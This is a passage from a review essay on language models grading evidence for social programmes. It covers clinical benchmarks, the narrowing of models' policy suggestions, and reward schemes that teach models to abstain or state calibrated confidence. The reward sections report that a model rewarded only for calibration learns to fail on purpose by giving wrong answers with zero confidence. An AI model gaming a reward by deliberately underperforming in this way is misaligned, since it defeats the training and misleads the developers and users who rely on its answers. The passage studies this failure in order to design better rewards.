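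In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, GPT-5 models matched the experts overall but were still weak at criticizing methods and spotting contradictions.

The most recent results come from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on Chinese-language questions written by doctors. On 319 multiple-choice questions about what guidelines recommend, every system scored at least 97.5 per cent. On 365 real laboratory reports, where the system had to notice the clinical problem unprompted, scores ranged from 18 to 45 per cent of the available points.

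The systems earned 77 per cent of the points for identifying relevant information in the reports, but only 17 per cent for matching it to evidence, 37 per cent for applying the evidence and 16 per cent for recommendations. The matching points required an answer to state the relevant rule and name a source, so missing citations may explain some of the low score. Longer answers scored higher in a test on two of the models. This exam didn't ask for evidence grades, but it shows that a model with near-perfect recall can do much worse on an open-ended case.

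### Knowing which source is better, and using it

A model that weighs evidence must also decide how much weight to give each source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios, none of them medical. In one type of scenario, two sources disagree about a simple fact, such as an object's location. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four of its last eight. If nothing else separates them and only two answers are possible, the source with the better record will be right seven times out of eight when they disagree. A model should therefore side with that source, and change its answer if the researchers swap the two records.

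The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show how far the models' choices shifted, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Shift when records swapped | Shift when order of reports changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
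| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

All seven models could almost always identify which source had the better record, but the two Qwen models and GPT-5.4 hardly used the records when choosing an answer. The order of the reports, which should not matter, affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers far more than the sources' records did. GPT-6 Sol used the records perfectly, so not all language models have this weakness.

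Qwen3.5-27B distinguished fairly well between repeated and new evidence. Its choices shifted by 2 points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second person passed on the same observation, and by 59 when the second person reported a separate observation.

Zhang and colleagues tried several fixes on three Qwen models. When the relevant facts were restated just before the decision, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller 9-billion-parameter model, no fix raised it above 1 point.

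The fixes also reduced the influence of order in the two larger models, but adding irrelevant text of similar length produced more than half of that reduction. Without this control, a tester would have overestimated how much restating the facts helped.

### One trial, two papers

A shared source is harder to spot in medical papers than in invented reports, because two papers with different titles and results can come from the same trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report on a migraine drug trial and two further papers, one from the same trial and one from an independent trial. It correctly identified the paper from the independent trial all ten times. In five separate conversations, they gave it the report and the other paper from the same trial, and asked it to assess the combined evidence. It counted the second paper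 as independent support every time.

The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. In two later cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake four times out of five, but it never did so when Krishna and colleagues told it to group papers by trial. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the error is, and some smaller models gave mixed or unusable answers. But the instruction is easy to add to a prompt and could also help with social programmes, since researchers often publish several papers on one trial as they follow participants into adulthood.

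### When a model sees only the abstract

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model may know only their abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to read full articles from eight journals and rate how strongly each stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, including one on health care, the discussion was the most cautious section. In the social science and humanities journals, the three sections were about equally confident.

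Thelwall inferred that models relying on abstracts may be overconfident, but did not test this by giving a model only the abstracts. The study used one model's ratings and one publisher's journals. MedEvidence compares abstracts with full texts more directly, but it measures accuracy, not confidence. The best models were usually more accurate with full texts (DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points), while most of the weakest were less accurate, probably because they handled long documents badly.

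Thelwall's result is mildly reassuring for social policy. To someone who reads only the abstract, a social science finding may not sound much firmer than it does in the paper's discussion. The paper may still overstate the finding throughout.

### How far the medical results apply to social policy

Little of this research tested social policy directly. The 224 Community Guide findings in Tayebi Arasteh's collection come closest, but they make up only about 1 per cent of the graded claims. GPT-5 correctly answered 66 per cent of the 108 public-health questions in Wang and Chen's set, about the same as its overall score.

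Models' tendency to avoid calling an effect uncertain probably carries over to social policy, and it could do more damage there. Two-fifths of the large education trials were inconclusive, and most programmes have no trial at all. Social policy also lacks a common scale for rating evidence. Thousands of Cochrane abstracts use GRADE's four levels, whereas a Toolkit padlock rating and a top-tier rating on Social Programs That Work measure different things. A model therefore needs a definition of "the strength of the evidence" before it can rate the evidence for a school programme.

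GRADE's five tests are still a good way to question an answer about a social programme. The claim that prison visits increase youth offending, for example, rests on randomized trials, so it would start at high certainty. But faulty randomization in the worst trial raises the risk of bias, the wide confidence interval makes the estimate of harm imprecise, and old American trials are indirect evidence for Costa Rica in 2026. A reviewer could reasonably rate the certainty moderate or low. An official who asked a model for these reasons as well as a grade could see which of them applied locally.

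## Climate, homelessness and poverty: the narrow lists models give when asked for solutions

An official who asks a language model how to reduce homelessness may never consider the programmes it leaves out, let alone ask how strong the evidence for them is. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) measured which solutions language models name and how training changes those answers. They mainly studied climate change, and ran a second test on homelessness and poverty.

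### Before and after post-training

A language model starts as a base model, which can only continue a text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. Peter and colleagues compared three models from each of eight open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3: a base model of roughly 8 billion parameters, a post-trained model of similar size and a larger post-trained model. They also included ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, and four fast, low-cost models from leading developers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano.

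The 29 models each answered 64 versions of one question, 50 times per version, for a total of 92,800 answers. In one version, the model had to describe the best concrete solution to the climate crisis in one sentence. Other versions replaced "best" with "most promising", or "solution" with "pathway".

GPT-5 mini extracted key terms, such as "solar power" or "carbon tax", from every answer. The researchers had a program group 12,000 of these terms by meaning, then corrected and named the groups by hand. The program assigned each remaining term to the group that was most common among the 20 labelled terms most similar to it. This gave 48 topics, and in a manual check nearly nine in ten assignments were right.

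To measure diversity, the researchers represented each term's meaning as a list of numbers and averaged the distance between every pair of terms in a model's 50 answers to the same prompt. If all 50 answers named only solar power, the average would be zero.

Base models gave the most varied answers. Post-training reduced the variety, and the larger post-trained models varied even less. The share of answers proposing renewable energy rose the most, while the shares proposing political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power fell.

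Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as about 45 times more likely to appear in a large post-trained model's answer than in a base model's. That figure is an odds ratio, so the change in frequency is much smaller. The last column below shows how often post-trained models would mention a topic, at each ratio, if base models mentioned it in 10 per cent of their answers.

| Topic | Test | Odds multiplied by | 10 per cent would become |
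|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | Climate | 45 | 83% |
| Universal basic income | Poverty | 27 | 75% |
| Reskilling | Poverty | 11 | 55% |
| Landlord reform | Poverty | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | Poverty | 0.037 | 0.4% |

These shifts are still very large, but post-training may not explain all of them. The prompt for base models began "If I had to describe", which invites a personal opinion, while the assistants received a plain instruction. Some of the measured variety also comes from misreadings of the word "concrete". One assistant recommended a reinforced concrete structure as the way to survive climate change, and one of the 48 topics contains terms such as "low-carbon concrete" and "fly ash".

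### Bigger models, a specialist and a brainstorm

The four models from leading developers mostly followed the same pattern, often more strongly, naming a popular topic nearly every time or an unpopular one almost never. But they mentioned carbon pricing and nuclear power more often than the open assistants did. Post-training therefore doesn't push every developer's models towards the same answers.

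ClimateGPT gave the most varied answers of any post-trained model, and its choice of topics was the closest to that of the base models. Peter and colleagues take this as support for having many specialised models instead of a few general ones. But one specialised model with 13 billion parameters is weak evidence for that, especially since smaller models gave more varied answers anyway.

In another test, models from the four leading developers each brainstormed 15 ideas, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then answered the original question in one sentence. This made the final answers somewhat more varied and brought back a few neglected topics, but alternative economic systems remained rare and clean transport became less common.

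The researchers scored only the final sentence. In the example they print, the revised list includes a methane policy, heat pumps for every neighbourhood, a ban on diesel fleets and payments for storing carbon in soil. The final sentence drops most of this detail and recommends a few broad measures, such as electrification and low-carbon materials. Someone who wants options would do better to ask for the list and keep it. The study may exaggerate how narrow a model's advice is, because it asked for the single best solution in one sentence.

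### Homelessness and poverty

The second test compared the eight base models with the eight large post-trained ones, using 64 questions, such as how to ensure that everyone has a stable place to live. It produced 51,200 answers and 64 topics. The average distance between terms fell from 0.71 in the base models to 0.59 in the post-trained ones. Because the post-trained models were also larger, the test can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size.

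Universal basic income and reskilling came up more often, and landlord reform and pension reform less often. Peter and colleagues worry that models therefore favour giving people money over tackling the housing market, for example by preventing predatory evictions. The topics are too rough to establish this. "Landlordship reform" includes the abolition of landlords, while eviction protection and rent control are separate topics. Another topic combines Housing First, an approach that gives homeless people a home without requiring treatment first, with public housing and "affordable housing initiatives". The topic counts therefore can't show how often models name Housing First itself, which an official would want to know.

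### How alike are the models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same narrowing across many subjects. It collected 26,000 real requests that had many possible good answers; 15 per cent of the requests involved brainstorming. It gave each model 100 of them, 50 times apiece, and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of model-request pairs. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a self-help page.

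Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less alarming than they look. The original study compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

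Neither team has usable human answers to compare with the models' answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80 per cent of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, but people have described time that way since ancient Greece. Housing officers asked for one solution to homelessness might also give similar answers.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the top 40 pages of a Google search. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 prompts for each. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped those that meant the same thing.

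Their measure is the effective number of different claims:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If four claims are equally common, D is 4. If one of the four makes up 70 per cent of the total and the others 10 per cent each, D falls to about 2.6, because a reader mostly meets the same claim.

Search results scored 3,110 for diversity on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. Diversity had risen over about three years in every model family except Qwen. Letting models draw on search results increased it considerably. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, as in the climate study.

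Someone who reads search results will therefore probably see more claims than someone who keeps questioning a chatbot. But Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, and few of their topics were about remedies for a social problem. A search for ways to raise attainment would also return many pages that recommend learning styles.

### Why the answers converge

One likely cause of these narrow lists is that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that this preference is systematic and that models learn from it to give conventional answers. This could be a particular problem for social policy, where a familiar programme such as Scared Straight can sound right and still fail. The paper proposes asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, which requires no new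 training.

The choice of training examples also affects how much output diversity a model loses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. One version learned first from the worked answers of just two other models and lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity at that stage. Another learned from a wider range of sources and lost 38 per cent. After later stages, both kept a little over a third of the original diversity. Versions that skipped the example answers and learned only from rewards kept 93 per cent on average.

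Narrowing isn't inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, and that training on suitable examples can correct either too little variety or too much.

A better prompt can make the most common idea less dominant, but it may not add much variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided clichés, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning didn't restore variety either.

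### A narrow answer can be a good one

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again on tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. On one set of programming problems, only 38 per cent of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from there being fewer wrong ones. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent came from narrowing among correct answers.

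Peter and colleagues didn't check the solutions against evidence of effect, so they couldn't separate evidence-backed ones from plausible-sounding ones. They state that their baseline doesn't measure the quality of the solutions, and they rely on other literature to argue that the neglected ones matter. Some of the answers that disappeared were no loss, such as one base model's claim that temperatures would rise by four degrees or more if people kept eating animals as they do now. An adviser who relied only on trial evidence would also rarely recommend an alternative economic system, because researchers can't randomly assign economic systems to towns.

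The solutions that models came to suggest more often aren't necessarily better supported by evidence. Reskilling became much more common in the poverty answers, but most of the employment and training interventions in Baron's count had disappointing results. The topic counts don't show whether the models recommended one of the programmes that worked.

Suppose one model always recommends one-to-one tuition and teaching pupils to monitor their own learning. Another gives a different list each time, with suggestions that include learning styles and stricter uniform rules. The second model would score higher on all the diversity measures above, even though the first would give a headteacher better advice.

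Repeating the same advice is more clearly a fault when the circumstances change. Levina (2026) and other researchers ran thousands of simulations in which models advised companies on strategy. The models chose the same fashionable strategies almost regardless of the company's situation, which the researchers call "trendslop". A comparable test for homelessness would ask models to advise one city with thousands of empty flats and another with none, and check whether the advice differed.

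### When models write the policy text

Even a well-chosen recommendation can lose its evidence when a model writes it up. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *SCI2POL*, tested 13 models on tasks involved in turning a scientific paper into a policy brief, a short summary for officials. They used 85 papers whose own authors had also published a brief. Expert-reviewed examples of model-written briefs showed several recurring faults:

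- They left out essential details, including numerical results and methods.
- They invented numbers or causal claims that the paper didn't contain.
- They used language too technical or wordy for officials.
- They made vague recommendations with weak support.

The examples show what goes wrong but not how often. The missing effect sizes are especially serious for social programmes, because without them an official can't tell whether a benefit is worth its cost.

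Wu and colleagues then trained three open models on 639 further pairs of papers and briefs. After this training, the largest, with 27 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o and the much bigger DeepSeek-V3 on their tests. Some of the gain may be in style, because another model had rewritten the training briefs to match the style of the experts' briefs, and a model also marked the written answers.

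*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) had models write recommendations from the findings of official reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Specialists rated 240 of GPT-4o's recommendations. They gave those written without an example 2.8 to 2.9 out of 3 for relevance to the findings, but judged only about 60 per cent of them actionable.

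It is unclear whether that is worse than usual, because the specialists didn't rate the human-written recommendations for actionability. The prompt behind the main results also included instructions to be concise and leave out context and rationale, which may have made the advice harder to act on. A recommendation can also be relevant and practical without anyone having tested whether it works.

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, removed the recommendations from ten papers on Chinese social security and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones. Experts compared the new recommendations with the originals. The models were good at designing policy systematically, but weaker at balancing competing interests and controlling financial risk. DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o in every respect.

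### Scoring a list against a database

In these writing tests, the models received the relevant research or findings. An official who asks an open question usually supplies none, so a test of open-ended advice has to score whatever the model suggests. Evaluators can do this by checking the suggestions against an evidence-graded database such as the Teaching and Learning Toolkit.

The example below is an invented list of ten suggestions for raising attainment, in the order given. The months of progress are the Toolkit's 2022 figures, except for two that were missing from that set and come from its current pages. The list presents "firm" suggestions as proven and "tentative" ones as things that may help. A suggestion counts as well supported if the Toolkit lists at least five months of progress for it, based on at least 80 studies. A real test should use the full padlock ratings.

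| Suggestion | Extra months | Wording | Well supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smaller classes | +2 | Tentative | No, effect too small |
| 2. Lessons matched to learning styles | No figure | Firm | No estimate |
| 3. One-to-one tuition | +5 | Firm | Yes, 123 studies |
| 4. Better training for teachers | No strand | Tentative | Not rated |
| 5. More homework | +5 | Firm | No, 43 studies |
| 6. Mentoring | +2 | Tentative | No, effect too small |
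| 7. Separate classes by attainment | 0 | Tentative | No, effect too small |
| 8. Summer schools | +3 | Tentative | No, effect too small |
| 9. More teaching assistants | +4 | Tentative | No, effect too small |
| 10. Stricter uniform rules | No figure | Tentative | No estimate |

Only one of the ten suggestions, or one of the seven with an estimate, is well supported. This share depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold were three months, summer schools and teaching assistants could also qualify, provided they had enough studies. Teacher training needs its own category, because its absence from the Toolkit doesn't mean it fails.

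A model could score 100 per cent on this measure by suggesting only tuition, so the tester must also count what the list leaves out. Of the ten strands that reached five months in 2022, this list names only tuition and homework. Some of the other eight may have too few studies to count as well supported, but metacognition certainly qualifies.

To see whether the order follows the evidence, the tester can compare suggestions two at a time. A difference of one month is too small to matter, so only the 14 pairs that differ by two months or more count. The suggestion with the larger effect comes first in eight of them (57 per cent), little better than the 50 per cent expected from a random order. Three of the six mistakes come from putting smaller classes first.

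The wording also does little to help a reader tell which suggestions are well supported. Three suggestions are worded firmly, but only tuition justifies it. The Toolkit rates the evidence for four of the ten as very limited or insufficient: homework, separate classes, learning styles and uniform. The list uses suitably tentative wording for two of these and firm wording for the other two.

Matching suggestions to the Toolkit's strands takes judgement. "More teaching assistants" could mean extra adults in the classroom or trained staff running a specific programme, and the Toolkit's average may fit one better than the other. So two people should match each list independently, without knowing which model wrote it. The tester should also ask each question many times, since a model may leave out metacognition in one answer and include it in the next.

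The most useful variation would be to compare two prompts, one that simply asks how to raise attainment and one that asks for approaches with good evidence from controlled studies. If the second list scored much better, that would show the model had information about the evidence but didn't use it until asked. If both lists scored badly, the model probably lacked enough information about the evidence, and giving it access to the database would be more promising than improving the prompt.

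## Training that rewards saying when the evidence is weak

Developers could also train a model to say when evidence is weak without being asked, which, unlike better prompts or database access, would change the model itself. They would probably use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns depends on which answers the program rewards, and with the simplest reward it learns to guess.

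### Why a mark for each right answer teaches guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the same as abstaining, a model with any chance of being right, even 5 per cent, has a higher expected score if it guesses. It also has no reason to sound unsure, because the wording of the guess doesn't affect the score.

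Many tests create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for software, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Neither the conservation exam nor the exam on 40 policy findings gives credit for it. A developer who wants high scores on such tests has little reason to train a model to abstain.

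### Charging for mistakes

The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs L points. The expected reward for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a cost of 1 point, answering pays when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With a cost of 3 the threshold is 75 per cent, and with a cost of 9 it is 90 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model knows how cautious to be. That would suit policy advice, where a school trying a free change to its homework can accept more risk of error than a ministry paying for a national programme.

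In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their method compares a model's answers to the same question and makes those that score above the average more likely. If two of four answers are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If two are right and two are abstentions, the average is +0.5, so abstaining becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it can't answer and to attempt those it can. If abstentions also scored −1, the model would learn nothing from a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, because they would all have the same score.

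The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The second column follows from the rewards, and the shares of right answers and abstentions are partly calculated from the study's other figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt only | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
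| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Compared with the reward that treats abstentions as errors, the neutral reward halved the wrong answers but lowered the share of right ones by about 4 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward balances the two best, but their measure of truthfulness, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also scores abstentions as zero. If a user valued an abstention at half a right answer, the +0.5 reward would score higher, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a mistake would harm the person asking.

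Teaching abstention by example worked much worse. The researchers took questions that a model had failed in all 256 attempts and trained it to imitate the answer "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 91 per cent of a set of simple mathematics problems, though it had solved 83 per cent of them before training. The model trained with the neutral reward solved 85 per cent and abstained on 3 per cent.

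### Paying for an honest percentage

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, but an adviser should be able to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q with each answer and rewarded it with

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single question. A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one given with 90 per cent confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong one given with 10 per cent confidence loses only 0.01.

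To see why this encourages honesty, take an answer with a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model chooses q, and the last term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

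Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they sorted the model's answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests (%) | Calibration error |
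|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| The same, prompted to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3 | 0.34 | 52.6 | 0.39 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward left accuracy almost unchanged and worked far better than a prompt. But a calibration error of 0.03 is less useful than it sounds, because a model that gave 62 per cent confidence for every HotpotQA answer would have a calibration error of about zero and a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so its confidence scores were only slightly more informative about which answers were right than that constant forecast. A separate model trained to judge the answers was nearly as well calibrated, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests.

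A second team, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), got similar results with the same reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The share of mistakes made with more than 70 per cent confidence fell from 89 to 4 per cent. Their analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there. If the same were true of evidence grades, training might bring out knowledge that a model doesn't state, though the search for such knowledge in clinical claims mostly found wording cues.

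Guo and colleagues also trained a model to flag doubt while it is still reasoning. It earned 5 points for a right answer without a flag, 3.5 for a right answer with one, 0 for a flagged mistake and −2 for an unflagged one. If flagging doesn't change the answer, and p is the chance of being right, a flag raises the expected score when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), which means when p is below 57 per cent. Software can respond to the flag by searching for documents. A model advising on schools could use a flag to prompt a check of the Toolkit before it recommends anything.

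### A model that gains by being wrong

It might seem simpler to reward calibration alone. Without the point for a right answer, a model that states its true probability can expect

−p(1 − p)

This is −0.25 when p is 50 per cent and −0.21 when it is 70 per cent, but zero when p is zero. The model can guarantee a score of zero by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Nearly all questions leave some doubt, so deliberate failure usually scores higher than an honest attempt. A model that always did this would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because all its answers would be wrong.

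Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on two collections of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. When they rewarded only the Brier score or only the logarithmic score (another proper scoring rule), the model's accuracy was at most 0.03 per cent on every dataset. When they rewarded only right answers, the same model solved 95 per cent of the easy problems in one mathematics collection and answered 66 per cent of the ordinary HotpotQA questions correctly.

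Adding a point for a right answer fixes the Brier reward because p − p(1 − p) equals p², which never falls as p rises. But the fix depends on how the two parts are weighted. The table gives an honest model's expected reward at different chances of being right. Where that reward is negative, the model does better by failing on purpose.

| Reward | p = 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
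| Brier only | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Right answer plus Brier | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Right answer plus double Brier | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Right answer plus log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

If the Brier score is given double weight, a model earns more reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its chance of success is below 50 per cent. With the log score, the threshold is about 65 per cent. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, the double-weight reward cut accuracy on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs from 63 to 53 per cent for easy questions, from 43 to 23 for medium ones and from 21 to 10 for hard ones. It caused almost no loss of accuracy on one mathematics collection but reduced accuracy to almost zero on the other. A developer who checked only overall accuracy on one dataset could easily miss the problem. The equal-weight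 reward that Damani and colleagues used kept accuracy close to normal on all four datasets.

### Does training beat a cheaper filter?

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether models can learn when not to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right was above t.

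The method that took the least work was to state the threshold in the prompt. In another, a filter prompted the model to judge whether its own answer was true, converted that response into a probability using 500 other questions, and showed the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. The team also trained the model by reinforcement learning, in four versions, and trained a separate selector to judge the original model's answers. The table averages results at thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent. Both sets of questions are factual, but all the training and calibration used the first, TriviaQA.

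| Method | TriviaQA questions answered (%) | Wrong among those answered (%) | TriviaQA points per 100 questions | NQ-Open points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4 | 42.9 | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6 | 22.1 | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2 | 23.0 | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

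Training easily beat the prompt. The selector also beat the filter, but training the model itself did not. The selector's three training runs took under two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24 hours. The comparison was uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning runs from 504. Results also varied a lot between runs, so the study doesn't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning.

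Comparing answers to the same question may make it hard to teach a model to abstain. If the model attempts an answer every time, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The comparison stays the same, so the model gets no signal that it should have abstained.

Too large a reward for holding back can also teach a program to hold back every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to solve mazes. It got 1 point for reaching the goal, a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square and 0 for an error. The program almost stopped retreating when the smaller reward was 0.1, but soon retreated every time when it was 0.3 or more. At the start of training it rarely reached the goal, so retreating was the better choice, and once it always retreated, it had no successes to learn from.

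Their remedy is to maximize

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

where c sets the level of caution. The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, which pushes the model to keep trying. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and cost only 3.1 percentage points of success. Success can't have been above 21 per cent to begin with, so the cautious model must have declined most of the problems. The team trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Something similar could let an official choose between a tentative list of ideas and a short list of safe ones.

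### "I don't know" and "nobody knows"

All these rewards concern the model's own chance of being right, but an adviser on social programmes also has to report the state of the research. If a headteacher asks whether school uniform raises attainment, the reply "I don't know" may be true, but it describes only the model's own knowledge. "There are too few good studies to tell" is a factual claim about the research, and a model that knows the Toolkit can make it with high confidence. A marking program that counted both replies as abstentions would give the informed answer no more credit than the uninformed one.

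The difference affects what the headteacher should do next. If the answer is known but missing from the model, a quick search may find it. If nobody knows, searching won't help, and the school could run a small trial or spend its money on something else. If the model says only that uniform has a 50 per cent chance of working, the headteacher can't tell which case applies.

Tan and colleagues leave open whether, in general, a model should answer "not enough information" with 100 per cent confidence or make a guess with almost none and point out what is missing. For evidence on interventions, it seems clear that "insufficient evidence" should be one of the possible right answers, and that a model giving this answer should report how confident it is that the evidence is insufficient.

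Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, come part of the way by training a model towards a graded target instead of a verdict of right or wrong. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted the result into a probability of error. The model's reward fell as its stated uncertainty moved away from this figure. Calibration error on trivia questions dropped from 42 to 7 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a Brier reward. (The team fixed the answers in advance, so the model couldn't profit by failing on purpose.)

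Their target still describes the model's own uncertainty, whereas an evidence grade would have to come from reviewers. Their reward also depends on the absolute difference between two numbers, which encourages a model unsure of the grade to give its median guess. The ranked probability score used earlier for ordered grades would reward the model for reporting how likely each grade is.

### An example with the Toolkit's ratings

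These training studies mainly used trivia, mathematics, code and medical diagnosis. None used ratings of social programmes, so the example below is hypothetical, though its ratings are real. It groups the Toolkit's padlocks into three grades: insufficient (none), limited (one or two) and solid (three or more). The model gives a probability for each grade, and its reward is 1 minus its ranked probability score, so the highest possible reward is 1.

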